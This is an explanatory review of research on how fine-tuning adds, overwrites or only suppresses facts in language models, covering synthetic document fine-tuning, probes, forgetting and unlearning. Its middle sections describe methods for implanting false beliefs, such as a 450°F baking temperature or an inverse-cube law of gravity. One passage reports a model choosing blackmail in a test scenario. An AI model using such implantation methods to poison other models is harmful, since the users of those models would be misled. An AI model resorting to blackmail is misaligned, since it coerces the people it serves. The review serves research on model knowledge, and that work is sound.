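Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a different explanation. They trained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions in which one attribute, such as university, was new for every person. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the models had already learned about. Mixing in familiar examples of the same attribute reduced the drop. The models now attended less to the person's name and more to the surrounding words, and accuracy also fell on questions with similar wording. Adding a few familiar facts near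 the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. Wording can't explain the difference between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, since the questions were identical, but both mechanisms may operate in practice.

Training a model on even one new fact can change its answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model learned from a single text that vermilion is the colour of joy, and then gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. The best predictor of such errors was how low a probability the model had assigned to the key word before training, with a threshold at about one in a thousand.

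### Facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

A model can learn a fact and still fail to give it when asked in another form. Jang and colleagues showed this with two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M. They first trained one copy on invented capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and instructions. They then gave both copies the same training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

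Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. The team then tried "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen. The copy with varied earlier training answered 97.7% correctly, while the other scored 0%, even after training four times as long on the new facts.

The earlier training didn't have to cover the same subject or even be accurate. Training on currencies brought the score for capitals to 90.0%, and training on wrong capitals brought it to 63.9%. The model had evidently learned how to respond to a type of request, separately from any particular fact. The copy that failed also contained the facts. Replacing that copy's internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful statement prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%.

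Varied practice didn't help with every form. Even the better copy scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is". But the problem is probably milder in commercial chatbots, because their earlier training includes many kinds of request. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list-form requests without special preparation.

A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't name Bob's wife. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model with a billion weights almost never answered such reversed questions correctly after ordinary training, but did so half the time after a change to the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order, since models that saw facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions. According to *The Illusion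 of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), reversal works only if the model had to predict both names during training, and even then the model seems to store each direction separately. This matters in medicine because a drug label goes from the drug to the conditions it treats, while a doctor usually starts with the condition.

Models also often fail to recall facts they stored during pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts tested, although they had stored nearly all of them. Letting the models reason before answering cut this to 11–12%.

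### What predicts successful learning

A fact is easier to teach if pretraining left some trace of it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the codes for 800 terms from a medical vocabulary, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If any was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code, which corresponds roughly to WeaklyKnown or better. After 20 passes through the training data, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn one without.

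Learning some codes from a second vocabulary, for genes, rarely helped the model with the rest. Only 22 of 379 untrained codes (5.8%) became correct, and the model had latent knowledge of most of those. Codes are arbitrary, so this result probably understates how much learning some ordinary facts helps with others. Of 43 gene codes the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. The risk of such errors was about 90% lower for codes that were also in the training set, which suggests that developers should include in the training data the important facts a model already knows.

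Whether a model extends a new fact to related cases depends on how it organises its existing knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models invented facts that followed a hidden rule. In a fictional novel, for example, every European place might have a crab as its emblem and every Asian place a zebra. They then asked about places outside the training set, so a model had to use what it knew about continents to answer correctly.

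Before this training, the researchers tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could identify a place's continent from the model's internal representation of the place's name. Across 70 kinds of fact, the classifier's accuracy correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The models' ability to state the original fact predicted success less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. So a model might name a drug's class correctly and still not apply a new warning about that class to drugs that the warning doesn't list.

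### One guideline taught two ways

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training text for teaching invented facts to Qwen3 models. One repeated a single statement in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a described situation, and contrasts with common knowledge. A strict score required the answer to the question, while a lenient one also accepted responses that stated the fact correctly without answering the question.

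The lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one when models were trained on repeated statements, compared with 3 to 4 points when they were trained on varied examples. Models trained on repeated statements could often recite a fact without being able to apply it, and eight times as much repetition didn't consistently help. But training on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it reduced the gap to 5.4 points, so the training text doesn't need to include examples of applying the fact.

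In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one copy of a model repeatedly on a single document, a guideline for an invented drug called quelavar: "Patients should have a blood copper test ten days after their first dose of quelavar." The developer trains a second copy on 24 documents, including a question and answer, a story about a patient whose test is due, and a comparison with drugs that need no test. The table applies the findings of O'Neill and colleagues to the first four questions and the research on reversal to the last.

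| Question | Correct answer | One document, repeated | 24 varied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What monitoring does quelavar need? | A copper test ten days after the first dose | Usually correct | Usually correct |
| When should someone new to quelavar have their copper checked? | After ten days | Usually correct | Usually correct |
| Ana took her first dose on 3 March. When is her test due? | 13 March | Less reliable; may only recite the rule | More reliable |
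| Would a cholesterol test on that day satisfy the guideline? | No, because it doesn't measure copper | Less reliable; may only recite the rule | More reliable |
| Which drug requires a copper test after ten days? | Quelavar | Almost never correct | Likely only if some documents name the drug last |

Both copies were trained on the same reputable guideline, and a tester who asked only the first two questions would find no difference between them.

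### Twenty facts in succession

A developer may want to add new guidelines to a model as they appear. O'Neill and colleagues simulated this by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty facts in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts, using the strict score. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. For a second set of facts, the results were 2.9% and 36.8%.

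Another experiment showed that retention depended on how the team taught the later facts. The team taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the training text for each stage. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

| First fact taught by | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
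| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Even if a developer teaches a model this year's guideline with excellent training text, the model can therefore still forget it if the developer teaches next year's badly. Larger weight updates may explain part of the effect, because repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied text. Most of the invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it cools, also conflicted with general knowledge, and a model might retain a plausible new guideline better.

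The forgotten facts still left a trace. For each fact, the team compared the log-probability ℓ that the model gave to a sentence stating it at three points: before learning the fact, just after learning it, and at the end of the sequence. The share of the increase that remained is

(ℓ_end − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. The median share in those cases was 69%. The wrong answers usually contained material from a fact the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones. However, a raised probability for one sentence doesn't establish that anyone could recover the fact.

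Training on varied examples didn't prevent damage to the model's other abilities. After it was trained on twenty facts, its average score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still use facts given in the prompt. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, it scored about 46% when it had to recall the fact and 77.4% when the prompt included it.

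## Replacing facts the model already holds

Correcting a myth differs from adding a new fact because the model already gives an answer. The third premise is that fine-tuning will replace that answer wherever the curated corpus contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers have mostly tested whether fine-tuning can replace true facts with false ones, rather than the reverse. They take a model that gives a correct answer, train it on documents that assume a false one, and measure how far the model adopts the false answer. Using false claims makes the results easier to interpret. If a model recommends baking cakes at 450°F, it almost certainly learned that from the fine-tuning documents, whereas a model that states a true fact may have known it before fine-tuning.

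### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They implanted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one claim in each copy of the model, and assessed belief depth by three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks that never mention it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when someone tells it to reconsider or argues against it.
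- Internal representation: the numbers that represent the claim inside the model resemble those for true statements.

"Belief" here means this behaviour and these internal states, and doesn't imply that a model believes things as people do. The team sorted the claims into four groups by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Group | Example of an implanted claim | What the model had learned |
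|---|---|---|
| After the pretraining data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the pretraining data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
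| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

Claims in the first group add to what the model learned in pretraining rather than replace it, and the model already rated many of them plausible before fine-tuning. Only the other three groups test whether fine-tuning overrides what the model learned.

### Three ways to implant a baking temperature

Recipes usually call for baking a cake at about 350°F. To replace that figure with 450°F, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which bakers use the higher temperature, including the reasons and consequences. They then tried three methods of implanting the new figure in the model.

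The simplest method was prompting. Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and the team kept the most effective one. To edit the weights directly, the team split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to particular weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F for the best temperature to bake a cake.

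The remaining method was synthetic document fine-tuning, or continued pretraining on many machine-written documents that all assume the chosen claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, produces ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. The team used LoRA to train on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They began each synthetic document with a tag, which they left out of the loss, so that the model would associate frequent mentions of the implanted subject with the tag rather than with ordinary conversation. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to bring up the subject uninvited. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention it to someone asking about careers in health policy.

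The team used another language model to classify each answer as matching the false claim or the true one, and excluded ambiguous answers. The table shows the general pattern for the 24 claims, with the cake as the example.

| Test | Example | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related task | Write the code for a smart oven | Mostly uses the claim | Mostly doesn't | Mostly uses the claim |
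| Indirect estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Mostly uses the claim | Mostly doesn't | Mostly uses the claim |
| Instruction to doubt | Answer from common sense, because recent training was false | Falls substantially | Weak | Falls slightly |
| Debate | Discuss the temperature with a model that argues for 350°F | Often gives way | Weak | Mostly holds |

The oven and maintenance questions never mention a baking temperature, so a model that had only memorised a sentence would probably fail them. Some models generalised further. One trained to accept the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the training documents were all in English, the models' answers matched the claims just as consistently in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

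In the debates, Claude spent four turns pointing out contradictions that followed from the false claim. Models trained on synthetic documents often argued back, citing details from the invented world. The team also asked models to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and these models usually failed unless the claim was highly implausible.

More reasoning made almost no difference either. The team implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and let it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched from one version of a claim to the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that people commonly advise 350°F, but its final answer was 450°F. Slocum and colleagues note that developers may not have trained such models to question claims they already treat as true, so a future model might do better.

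The results were different for egregious claims. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training did not override the original knowledge, since the old answer still appeared in some tasks, but tests using only physics problems would have missed this.

### Looking inside the model

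A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal states, on true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most egregious claims.

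This probe is weak evidence by itself, because prompted models gave similar results and then abandoned the claim under pressure. For a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to separate false from true, using these claims and 20 facts they had not implanted. Each probe had to classify a subject it had not seen in training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the pretraining data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So the most plausible false claims had become indistinguishable from real knowledge, at least to a linear classifier.

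A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated the internal states of Qwen3-8B into words as it processed a claim, then counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim. In a model trained on synthetic documents about that claim, they were rare for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. The training had evidently changed how the model processed one claim without making it accept false claims in general.

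### When both answers survive

Other experiments have replaced facts much less completely. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) changed the answers in 2,000 facts about capitals, authors, mothers, universities and categories, for example making Paris the capital of Germany. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise the altered pairs joined by a meaningless token, as in "Germany [X] Paris", and then used ordinary sentences to teach it what the token meant. Before training, the model knew 30% of the original facts.

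| Answers after training | Facts it had known | Facts it had not known |
|---|---|---|
| New, false answer only | 29.1% | 55.6% (may include some with both) |
| Both answers | 37.2% | Not given separately |
| Old, correct answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% (may include some with both) |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model gave the new answer at least some of the time for 66.3% of the facts it had known, so existing knowledge did not stop it from learning a contradictory answer. But it also still gave the old answer for 49.4% of them, so learning a new answer did not always remove the old one. The training succeeded more often at adding new answers than at removing old ones.

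Several differences could explain why Slocum and colleagues got cleaner results than Wu and colleagues. Their model was almost fifty times larger, and they trained it on thousands of varied documents about one claim instead of bare pairs covering 2,000 claims. They also dropped ambiguous answers, which would remove some replies that mention both versions of a fact. Wu and colleagues counted an answer wherever it appeared in the generated text, so one rambling reply could count as both versions.

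Supervised fine-tuning also fails to teach models some of the examples they train on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten datasets until the loss stopped falling, then turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions. They counted an example as unlearned if the model answered wrong in all five attempts. On average, 15.3% of examples were unlearned. Random guessing among four options would produce five wrong answers only about 24% of the time, so many of these failures probably reflect a consistent preference for a wrong answer.

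Xue and colleagues identify five causes, so conflict with pretraining accounts for only part of the 15.3%. The other four are missing background knowledge, contradictions within the fine-tuning data, forgetting of early examples, and too little training on rare or complicated examples. They detect conflict with pretraining by checking whether the base model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and they found that such answers tend to be hard to correct.

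### Conflicts that pretraining leaves behind

A model can hold two incompatible answers to the same question without any fine-tuning, because its pretraining text covers many years. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this with 8,746 changes of office, such as one chief executive succeeding another. They asked four base models who holds each post, with and without a date, and compared the probabilities of the earlier and later names. To exclude cases where a model had never learned the later name, they kept only changes for which the model gave that name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date.

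In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining records, the model favoured the earlier person when the question had no date and the later one when it did. These conflicts were most common for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Adding a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts. The new answer was already in the weights, but whether the model gave it depended on how the question was worded.

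The team then looked for where in the calculation the choice happens. They copied the internal state at the end of the dated question into the processing of the undated question, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this changed the answer to the newer name in 72–85% of conflicts. The effective layers were all in the later part of each model.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found something similar after creating the conflict themselves. They trained four models on biographies of invented people, half of whom had a second biography giving a different university or employer. They compared each model with a copy trained without the contradictory versions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in an answer rose steadily until about layer 40, with or without the contradictions in training. After that, it fell in the model trained on the contradictions,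 as probability moved to the competing answer, but kept rising in the other.

Interventions had less effect on real people and events. At the layer that worked best for invented people in GPT-2 XL, replacing the attention output with that of the conflict-free copy changed 21.4% of answers about invented people but only 9.4% of answers in a dataset of real subjects. Pham and colleagues found no general component for resolving conflicts and suggest that competing facts may occupy separate circuits. If so, training a model on a new guideline could strengthen one circuit without removing the other. That would explain why so many of the facts in Wu and colleagues' experiment had two answers, though it would not establish that the old answer could be brought back.

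### What decides which answer wins

The model's starting probabilities were a good predictor of success in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. Before any training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the true and false options. The measure is essentially the average over the questions of

x = log [p_false / (p_false + p_true)]

If the model assigns 350°F 99 times the probability of 450°F, x is log 0.01, or about −4.6. On most tests, a curve based on x alone explained roughly 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

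The amount of text also matters. The team tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model typically began to accept claims between 2,000 and 10,000 (about 1 to 5 million tokens). For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. For egregious claims, more documents continued to help. Acceptance of one such claim was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

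Variety in the training documents affects whether the model can use the claim. The team compared training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description with training on 40,000 documents written from many different prompts. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions, but much worse on indirect tasks and estimates. O'Neill and colleagues found the same with new facts.

To test how document quality affected the results, the team began with documents that contained contradictions, vague statements and unfilled placeholders. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly improved the results considerably. Making the documents more realistic or changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had little effect.

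Even labelling the documents as false often made little difference. The team added a notice to every document saying that someone had written it to make a language model believe something untrue, and in another version listed which parts were false. The model then accepted egregious claims less often, but its acceptance of the others hardly changed, although it could recognise the warning when asked about it. Training evidently reinforced the claims that followed the notice.

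A claim did not take hold, however, when the team trained the model on example conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. Conversations without the instruction could implant claims as effectively as documents did, provided the team trained the model on both the users' messages and the replies.

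In several model families with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, acceptance of six false claims stayed level or rose with model size.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the effect of this training without a separate run for each claim. They trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 claims, with each claim stated in a marked part of the prompt, then put new claims in that part. Acceptance of the new claims on simple questions rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. They counted only answers that used the claim without citing the prompt. But the model gave in to users' objections more often than models trained on documents about the specific claim.

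### Damage to other knowledge

Replacing a fact can affect answers on unrelated subjects. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various people, companies and substances were real or fictional. After training on synthetic documents that described an unusual behaviour for an AI, Qwen3-14B put the probability that Harry Potter was real at 55%, up from 1%. Models also became more likely to accept invented names as real, such as "tavoxidine", though these names appeared nowhere in the training documents.

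They attribute the damage to an interaction with post-training, the fine-tuning that turned the base model into an assistant. Their alternative, grafting, trains the change on the base model and then adds it to the assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

θ_assistant is the assistant's weights, and Δ is the change learned by the base model. The method was tested with five false claims. Ordinary training was also stopped early to compare models that accepted the claims about equally often.

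| Qwen3-14B (scores out of 100) | Accepts false claims | General abilities | Separates real from invented | Consistent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Assistant trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Assistant trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting kept nearly all of the model's general abilities, but the model accepted the claims somewhat less often. The team tried OLMo 3 models from successive stages of development, and avoided most of the damage only if the models learned the changes before post-training. The tag that Slocum and colleagues used also reduced confusion between real and invented things, but it weakened the intended behaviour.

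Training early carries a different risk, since later stages can undo it. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct before instruction tuning. Before instruction tuning, the model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Afterward it did so 31.5% of the time, close to the 37% for a comparison model trained without the documents. These documents concerned values rather than facts, but a company that trains a base model on medical journals and then turns it into an assistant should test whether the finished assistant retains what it learned from them.

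### From false claims to true corrections

The training loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so the process that implants 450°F should also be able to implant a correct answer. Corrections may often be easier. The model's knowledge of viruses supports the right advice on colds, whereas its knowledge of ovens and burnt crusts conflicts with 450°F. The web also contains both the myth and its correction. If a base model gives the correct answer one time in ten, the equivalent of x is log 0.1, or −2.3, a much better starting point than the −4.6 in the baking example.

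How easily fine-tuning implants a fact depends on how probable the model already finds it. A medical trial that overturns standard practice contradicts years of consistent literature, so its result could be as hard to implant as a subtle falsehood. Yet these are the cases where a reader would most want the model to follow the newer source.

Robustness should carry over, so a model thoroughly trained on the right advice would probably keep giving it when a user objects, but it would also keep repeating any mistake in the corpus just as firmly.

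These experiments differ most from training on an ordinary curated corpus in the text they use. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents that all asserted one claim. PC Chat's 1,000 or so clinical sources have to cover every subject, and even a large medical archive may state a given recommendation in only a handful of places. Archives also contain papers that recommended a treatment alongside later ones that rejected it. Most articles never mention the myth they contradict. A paper on how cold viruses reproduce implies that antibiotics won't help, but a model trained on it gets no direct practice in saying so.

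Articles that do address myths could strengthen them. The experiment with warning labels suggests that this might happen when a document repeats a myth at length under the heading "false". A typical health leaflet is safer because it states the myth once and the rest of the page gives the correct advice. Developers could test for this effect by comparing a model's answers about a myth before and after training on documents that address it.

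A developer could also rewrite each guideline as thousands of varied, consistent documents. Evidence from synthetic documents suggests that this would make the guideline much more likely to replace what the model learned in pretraining. However, the model would then be learning from machine-written text based on the reputable source, and it would learn any errors in the rewriting as effectively as the guideline itself.

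Xue and colleagues provide some direct evidence on replacing a model's false beliefs with accurate information. Where a base model was confidently wrong, they collected accurate documents from Wikipedia and specialist collections, continued pretraining on them, and repeated the supervised fine-tuning. Scores on four tests rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. On one set of medical exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 61.2% to 63.7%. Using the same method to supply missing knowledge raised scores on other medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4 to 14.1 points. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, and a small rise on a whole test could still mean that the model had corrected a large share of its confident errors. The results suggest that accurate documents help, but they don't show that the documents always override what the model learned earlier.

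Developers who want to show that fine-tuning on their sources overrides pretraining should test questions that the base model confidently gets wrong, and count how often the old answers appear as well as the new ones. For facts that Wu and colleagues' model already knew, the success rate was 66.3% when the new answer only had to appear, and 29.1% when the old one also had to be absent.

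## Whether displaced knowledge is erased or only hidden

When a model stops repeating the myth about antibiotics and colds, fine-tuning may have erased the information behind it or only suppressed it. Suppressed information might return without anyone supplying it again. This matters for the fourth premise, that what the model learned elsewhere no longer shapes its answers.

### Four tests

Researchers have four main tests for distinguishing suppression from erasure. Each can provide evidence that information survived, but none can prove that it was erased.

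The simplest way to test whether displaced knowledge survives fine-tuning is to ask the question again in other words, in another language, or with worked examples in the prompt. If the old answer comes back, the information probably survived. If it doesn't, the information may still be in the weights. The tester may not have found a wording that retrieves it, or there may be no such wording.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure how likely the old answer is even when the model never gives it. The answer's rank is often more informative than its probability. If "antibiotics" has fallen to a probability of one in ten thousand as a cure for colds but still ranks above every other wrong treatment, fine-tuning has probably made the answer less likely without removing the association between antibiotics and colds. The word might also rank high because it is common, so the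 tester should check how it ranks for illnesses with no such myth.

A probe is a classifier trained to detect the old information in the model's internal states, so it may learn the information from its training examples instead of finding it in the model. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by training their probe only on material that fine-tuning had kept and testing it on material that fine-tuning had dropped. Even a sound probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier found nothing in the places it searched.

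The remaining test is to retrain the model on the old material and see whether it learns faster than a model that was never trained on it. Faster learning suggests that much of the knowledge survived, provided the two models had otherwise similar training. A model trained on English learns French faster than one with random weights, so a model trained on both languages that can no longer use French should be compared with one trained only on English.

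Slow recovery is harder to interpret because retraining has to undo the suppression before the old behaviour returns. In a single run, Luo and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model took longer to resume using the simplest rules of a grammar than an untrained model took to learn them. Yet the probe could still extract the relevant information from the fine-tuned model almost perfectly.

### Two speeds of forgetting

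The artificial grammar in that experiment produces sequences of 16 tokens. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and in each of four rounds, every symbol turns into a pair of symbols. Each symbol has six possible pairs, which are interchangeable like synonyms. Each pair can come from only one symbol, so one can always work back from the tokens to the starting symbol.

The main experiment had these steps:

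1. Pretrain a small model, with 12.6 million weights, for a million steps on sequences that use all six rules for every symbol.
2. Delete three of the six rules for each symbol, and fine-tune the model for up to ten million steps on sequences that use only the other three.
3. At intervals, let the model generate sequences and count how often it uses a deleted rule.
4. Replace a kept rule in an input with a deleted synonym, and measure how much the model's internal state changes.
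5. Give the model inputs full of deleted rules whose correct continuation uses kept ones, and measure how well it predicts that continuation.

The deleted rules that produce the final tokens disappeared from the model's output first, and those applied to the starting symbol took about five times as long to disappear. The model's internal representations of the rules and its ability to interpret them lasted orders of magnitude more steps, then began to deteriorate at about the same time.

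Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how the weights move. The learning rate, η, sets the approximate size of each step. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, t steps move it by about ηt. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore about

- d/η for a steady push
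- (d/η)² for random drift

Across three learning rates, the old behaviour disappeared as expected under a steady push, while the representations behind it disappeared as expected under random drift. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make the behaviour take ten times as long to disappear and the representations a hundred times as long. So the fine-tuning data taught the model to stop using the deleted rules, but accumulated noise gradually erased its knowledge of them.

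To check this, the team changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, while the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

Ordinary training settings also affected how long the representations survived. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved them throughout the run. Strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, destroyed them sooner. Neither setting changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. Two health chatbots could therefore give the same answers but retain very different amounts of what they learned in pretraining.

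The team then tested real language by pretraining a model with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, and fine-tuning it on English alone. The model largely stopped producing French well before step 100. To see whether it could still process French, they compared its internal states for French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of states became more alike, a sign that the model was losing its understanding of French, only after about 100 steps.

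Before that point, retraining on both languages restored the model's French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model with no French took to learn it. Results for English and Turkish were similar. Two larger models for writing code showed the same separation only in limited cases.

Training erased French from the bilingual model within a thousand steps, or about 33 million tokens, which is a modest fine-tuning run. But the model was tiny, and the new data contained no French. A medical corpus still mentions colds, antibiotics and patients who ask for them, so the model would keep training on the ideas behind the myth. The myth would therefore probably last longer than the French did. Correcting a myth also differs from these experiments because it supplies a contradictory answer, while the main grammar experiment only removed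 some of the options.

### Recall that collapses and returns

Facts can also disappear from a model's answers and return during the same training run. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, pretrained a small model on biographies of 4,000 invented people. They divided the possible employers, birthplaces and other answers into two equal sets, using one for half of the people (group A) and the other for the rest (group B). They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's set.

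Recall of group A's facts fell to 12% after about 50 steps. It then partly recovered, although the training data contained nothing about group A, before declining slowly. At the low point, the model still ranked the correct answer above the others in group A's half for 86% of the facts. For someone in group A from Boston, for example, the model typically preferred a city from the other half but still ranked Boston above the other cities in group A's half. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without a collapse.

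The explanation builds on the idea that learning a fact changes the model's answers about similar subjects. All questions about birthplaces look alike to the model, so each new fact pushes on every old one. Early in training these pushes agree, because all the new answers lie in the same half. In a simplified model of memory, the internal state h for an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

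dh/dt = −α · δ̄

where α is how much the facts' representations have in common, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact is involved, so all the old facts shift together. Their positions relative to one another survive, but the shift favours the new answers for all of them.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each of the model's internal states to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. Once the model starts learning the new facts individually, the shift hurts its answers about them too, so training reduces it. Changes specific to each old fact continue to build up and cause the later decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the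 slow decline remained.

They call the temporary loss "spurious forgetting", a term from earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples restored lost answers.

They also tested the pretrained language model OLMo 2 1B on 422 facts. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and another on real products and their manufacturers. To undo the shared shift, they calculated how each weight matrix had changed during fine-tuning and found the single direction that accounted for the largest share of the change, typically about 15% measured by squared size. They then subtracted the change along that direction.

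| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. Most of the missing facts were therefore still in the weights. Subtracting the non-random direction also removed many new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. For the products, the altered model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones, whereas during ordinary training the model recalled only 72% of the old facts when it knew 66% of the new ones.

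With real products, the model never regained the old facts during training. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping the model answer. New medical facts are probably similar, since a drug's class is a clue to its use. A model fine-tuned on them might keep failing questions whose answers it still stores.

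### Removing knowledge or never including it

Researchers can judge whether training has removed a model's knowledge of a subject by comparing that model with one never trained on the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text on a sensitive area of biology. They compared these with a model that was trained on the text and then trained further to disrupt its internal processing of the subject.

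On ordinary questions, the two approaches suppressed the knowledge about equally well. But fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, while it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the subject. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the subject, using about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods of suppression typically failed within a few hundred steps.

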